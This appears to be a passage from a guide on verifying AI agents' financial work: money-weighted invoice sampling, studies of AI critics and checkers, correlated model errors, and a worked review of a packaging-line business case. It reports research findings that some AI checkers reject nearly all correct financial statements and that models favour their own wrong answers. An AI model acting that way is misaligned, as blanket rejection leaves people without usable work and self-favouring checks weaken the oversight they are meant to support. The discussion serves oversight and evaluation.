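An ordinary random sample is a poor way to find a rare large error. Suppose a company pays 9,990 invoices of €200 and ten of €400,000 in a month. If one of the large payments is wrong, a random sample of 300 invoices has only a 3% chance of including it. The reviewer will probably find no errors and correctly report that fewer than 1% of invoices are wrong, but the company will still have lost €400,000.

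Sampling weighted by money gives every euro the same chance of selection. The reviewer lists the payments, picks a random starting point in the first €20,000, then counts forward in steps of €20,000 and selects the payment at each point. This gives about 300 selections. Every €400,000 payment is certain to be selected because it is much larger than the €20,000 step. The ten large payments take up about 200 selections and the small invoices the other 100, so the reviewer opens about 110 invoices instead of 300.

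If all 110 are correct, the three-divided-by-n rule applies to the money, so the company can be 95% confident that it overpaid by less than about €60,000, or 1% of the total.

This method is weak at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent enters a €20,000 invoice as €200, the mistake makes the invoice unlikely to be selected. This matters less for payments, because an underpaid supplier will complain.

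A company that finds this too complicated can check every large payment and a random sample of the rest. Similarly, the PCAOB says auditors should examine an item individually if, in their judgement, they can't justify the risk of leaving it out, for example because an error in it could exceed the total misstatement they can tolerate. They must also use the errors in a sample to estimate the errors in all the items it came from. If a sample of 100 of the 9,990 small invoices contains €50 of errors, the estimate for all of them is about €5,000.

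### A critic for nine invoices

A second AI system can read every invoice cheaply, so many companies will want to use one as a checker. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounts payable case in which AI agents had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses for the first quarter of 2025. One agent planned the work and set the criteria for success in advance, others wrote and ran the code, and a critic, which ran on a different AI company's model, could reject the result.

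The critic caught three extraction errors:

| Supplier | Missing information | Attempts until the critic accepted the result | What could have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Invoice number | 4 | No way to detect a duplicate |
| Telecommunications | Date of issue | 2 | Cost booked in the wrong period |
| Cloud services | Total amount | 2 | An empty amount in later calculations |

The system then matched eight of the nine invoices and correctly reported that the ninth was still awaiting payment.

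The researchers also compared the team with a single agent on the same task, which contained a $40 discrepancy. The single agent found it in six of ten trials and was highly confident in all ten. The team got 18 of 20 right but took about four minutes instead of one or two. With so few trials, chance could explain part of the difference.

The researchers then took five trials in which the single agent had been right and asked it to verify its answer. In three of them, it switched to a wrong answer. Because the researchers had chosen only correct answers, checking could not have improved accuracy, yet they conclude that self-checking makes it worse.

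All the researchers work for Isotopes AI, the company that built the system. They report a 92.1% success rate over 522 real sessions, but they counted a session as successful if the user did not reject the result, so a session with an overlooked error would have counted as a success. They also couldn't measure how often the critics rejected correct work. The three errors in the invoice case were missing fields, which an ordinary program could catch by rejecting any invoice without a number, a date or an amount.

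### Checkers that reject everything

Auditing a set of accounts is harder than noticing an empty field. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into financial statements of large listed companies and gave the models invented transactions to check the statements against. GPT-4 correctly identified every statement as faulty or error-free. When a statement had a single error, it located the error 74% of the time. It completed only 4% of full audits, which also required it to explain the error, cite the accounting standard and correct the table.

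GPT-4 is very old, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The gap between noticing a problem and fixing it is still worth testing, because a checker that reports only that something is wrong leaves most of the work to a person.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake and reject correct accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested 14 models on 43 correct financial statements and 62 with one error each. Nine models rejected 95% to 100% of the correct statements. The instructions may have contributed, because they listed simplified sums that real accounts don't always follow. A checker like this catches nearly every error but is useless, because a person has to check everything again.

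One model raised no false alarms and caught 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded as in a real report. It caught every error when the figures weren't rounded, probably because odd decimals made the changed figures easy to spot. Panda tested a program with 15 fixed accounting rules on a larger set. The program caught 53% of the errors and also raised no false alarms. It found every error that broke one of its rules, however small, and missed the rest.

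Even the good result leaves room for doubt. With no false alarms in 43 correct statements, the true rate could still be about 7%. If the same rate applied to 9,900 correct invoices, a clerk would have to clear almost 700 false alarms a month. The cost of an AI check therefore has two parts:

Cost per invoice = price of running the check + chance of a false alarm × cost of clearing it

Suppose the check costs €0.10 per invoice to run and catches 40% of errors, saving €0.80 on an average invoice of €200. A clerk needs 20 minutes to clear a false alarm, which costs €20. If 2% of invoices trigger false alarms, the check costs about €0.50 per invoice in total and is worthwhile. At 5%, it costs about €1.10, which is more than it saves.

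### Whether models share their mistakes

A second model helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and whether a second model helps seems to depend on the task.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each.

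| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (57%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. Adding a different model therefore helped, but the pair would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was different. Song used an automatic keyword comparison to decide which errors counted as found, and did not check the results by hand.

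In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models judged whether other agents' work met written criteria, and on average only 16% to 21% of their mistakes overlapped. Errors were much more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

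A second model is probably useful for checking whether a contract contains the clause that a report cites, since the answer is in the document. It is probably much less useful for judging whether the packaging line will save €300,000 a year. The board would learn little more from three models that agree on that figure than from one.

The checker should also run on a different model from the writer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even with no indication of which model had written them. Kaddour and colleagues found this preference in GPT but the opposite in Gemini.

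The reviewer's instructions also matter. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12% of 145 known errors in scientific manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the content. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points by telling reviewers to look for bugs. With GPT, though, this instruction only lowered the reviewer's confidence in solutions generally, including correct ones.

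### Reviewing the packaging line before the board decides

A business case needs a different kind of review from an invoice. These six steps would have caught the errors in the packaging line draft:

1. List the claims that carry the decision. A 40-page draft may contain 200 statements, but the board would change its mind over only a handful. The history of the production site isn't among them.
2. Trace each claim to its source. The reviewer opens the maintenance log or the quotation itself, not the agent's summary of it, and checks that the source supports the claim.
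3. Recompute the model from original data. The reviewer starts with an empty spreadsheet, because checking the formulas in the agent's spreadsheet would leave its choice of data untouched.
4. Find the assumption that would reverse the result. For each important figure, the reviewer works out how far it can move before the line stops being worth buying, and asks whether it could plausibly move that far.
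5. Have someone outside the drafting chain argue against the proposal. This person did not write the draft, supply its figures or ask for the machine.
6. Record what the reviewer checked and what nobody checked, and put the record on the first page.

In the draft, the €300,000 of yearly savings consists of €180,000 from fewer stoppages and two amounts of €60,000 for staff. The first two steps produce a short table:

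| Claim | Source | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The line costs €1.2 million | Binding quotation | Correct, including installation |
| It prevents 400 hours of stoppages, worth €450 each | Maintenance log | In 100 of those hours, the old line was waiting for packaging film |
| Operations saves €60,000 in overtime | Payroll | Correct |
| Finance saves €60,000 in personnel costs | Finance's forecast | The same overtime again |
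| The line lasts six years | Supplier's brochure | No independent evidence |

The recalculated saving is then €195,000 a year, with €135,000 from fewer stoppages (300 × €450) and €60,000 from overtime. The line needs to save about €259,600 a year to break even. Either correction alone would keep it from doing so, since the saving would be €240,000 without the double counting or €255,000 without the film delays.

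The fourth step would have given reason to doubt the draft even without the maintenance log. Assuming the rest of the draft was right, the line would lose money if 90 or more of the 400 hours had some cause other than breakdowns. A shift supervisor could say whether that was likely.

The person arguing against the line should make the best case for an alternative, here a repair for €200,000. General scepticism is easy to ignore, so for each objection they should name the claim they dispute and the evidence that would settle it. A second model can draft objections, but an expensive one won't necessarily produce better criticism. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect misleading company reports, found that models built for reasoning did not consistently do better.

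The record for the board could show that the reviewer confirmed the price and overtime, corrected the figures for stoppages and personnel costs, and found only the brochure as evidence for the six-year life. The directors would then know what they were relying on, which may also matter if someone later questions whether they relied on the report in good faith.

The six steps together are a reasoned proposal that has not been tested, though there is some evidence for parts of it. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that agents were good at extracting data for financial models but often failed to produce models that were consistent and easy to audit, which supports recomputing the models. The experiments on bug-finding instructions support asking for objections, though they tested AI reviewers of code, not people reviewing investments. The list of claims, the search for the assumption that would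 reverse the conclusion, and the first-page record rest on reasoning alone.

### How many hours to spend

A company can't do all this for every report. How much review a report needs depends on how much money is at stake and how much of it the company could recover after discovering a mistake. The levels below are also a proposal, and the hours are planning estimates that a company should replace with its own after a few months.

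| Level | What the reviewer does | When to use it | Time | Cost at €60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Compares sampled invoices with the order and contract | Small payments that are easy to recover | 5 minutes each | €5 each |
| Source check | Does steps 1, 2 and 6 | Decisions up to €50,000, or ones the company can cancel cheaply | 2 hours | €120 |
| Recalculation | Adds steps 3 and 4 | Decisions up to €500,000, or smaller ones that are hard to undo | 8 hours | €480 |
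| Full independent reconstruction | Two people start from the problem and the original data without reading the draft, price the alternatives, and then do all six steps | Larger decisions that are hard to undo | 50 hours | €3,000 |

A reviewer can use the review-cost rule to check whether the highest level of review is worth its cost. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong enough to reverse the decision, and a wrong decision costs €91,000, the loss on the packaging line from double counting alone. If a recalculation catches 40% of such errors, it saves an average of €3,640 per draft. If a full reconstruction catches 70%, it saves €6,370. The reconstruction therefore saves €2,730 more, which barely covers its €2,520 of extra work.

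The loss on the line is about €299,000 when the film delays are included. The reconstruction then saves almost €9,000 more than the recalculation and is clearly worthwhile. In both cases the loss is less than €1.2 million, because the company gets a machine that saves some money.

The company can sometimes limit the loss from a wrong decision instead of reviewing the decision more thoroughly. If the supplier will rent out a similar line for three months, the company can see how many stoppages it prevents before buying one, and a mistake costs only the rent. The company should also set the level of review by the size of the whole investment rather than by each report, because managers can split an investment into several reports as easily as into several invoices.

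### Comparing the forecast with what happened

The formulas above need an error rate for business cases, which hardly any company has. A company can get its invoice error rate from a careful sample, but it can only learn how often its business cases are wrong by waiting and comparing their forecasts with what happened.

The comparison has to begin before the board approves the packaging line, with someone writing down each expected saving and how and when to measure it. If the company leaves this until a year later, the managers who wanted the line may choose whichever measure looks best. The measures would be hours of stoppage by cause, from the maintenance log, and overtime, from the payroll, both adjusted for how much the plant produced. Without that adjustment, if orders fell by a fifth, the resulting drop in overtime would be counted as a saving from the line.

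Suppose that after a year the line has prevented 290 hours of stoppages and €60,000 of overtime. The saving is 290 × €450 + €60,000 = €190,500, or about 64% of the €300,000 forecast. Unlike the total, the breakdown shows where the draft went wrong. The overtime forecast was accurate, but the personnel saving never existed, and most of the remaining shortfall is due to film that still arrives late.

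One business case shows little about the agent that wrote it, but the results of several can change how the board reads the next draft. If ten approved projects have delivered 80% of their forecast savings on average, the board should count a forecast of €300,000 as about €240,000 until someone gives a reason to expect more.

A company that judges each report as a whole needs years to learn much about how often its reports are wrong. If it checks 20 business cases and finds no serious error, it can only say, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% are seriously wrong. Checking individual claims is faster, since 20 reports may contain 300 of them. But claims in the same report often depend on each other, so 300 claims are weaker evidence than 300 separate invoices.

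The approved projects also give a distorted picture of an agent's accuracy. Even if its forecasts are right on average, some will be too high and some too low, and boards tend to approve the projects with high forecasts. Those projects will then disappoint as a group, even though the agent isn't biased. The company also never sees the good projects it rejected because their forecasts were too low. It can correct part of this by fully reconstructing a few randomly chosen reports each year, including some for rejected projects.

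Agents may eventually learn from outcomes as well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents by rewarding them when their stated confidence matched the eventual result. Their confidence then helped identify early which tasks they would fail, and they did not get worse at the tasks. However, the experiment used small models and text-based games whose results are known within minutes, while it takes six years to find out whether a packaging line was worth buying.
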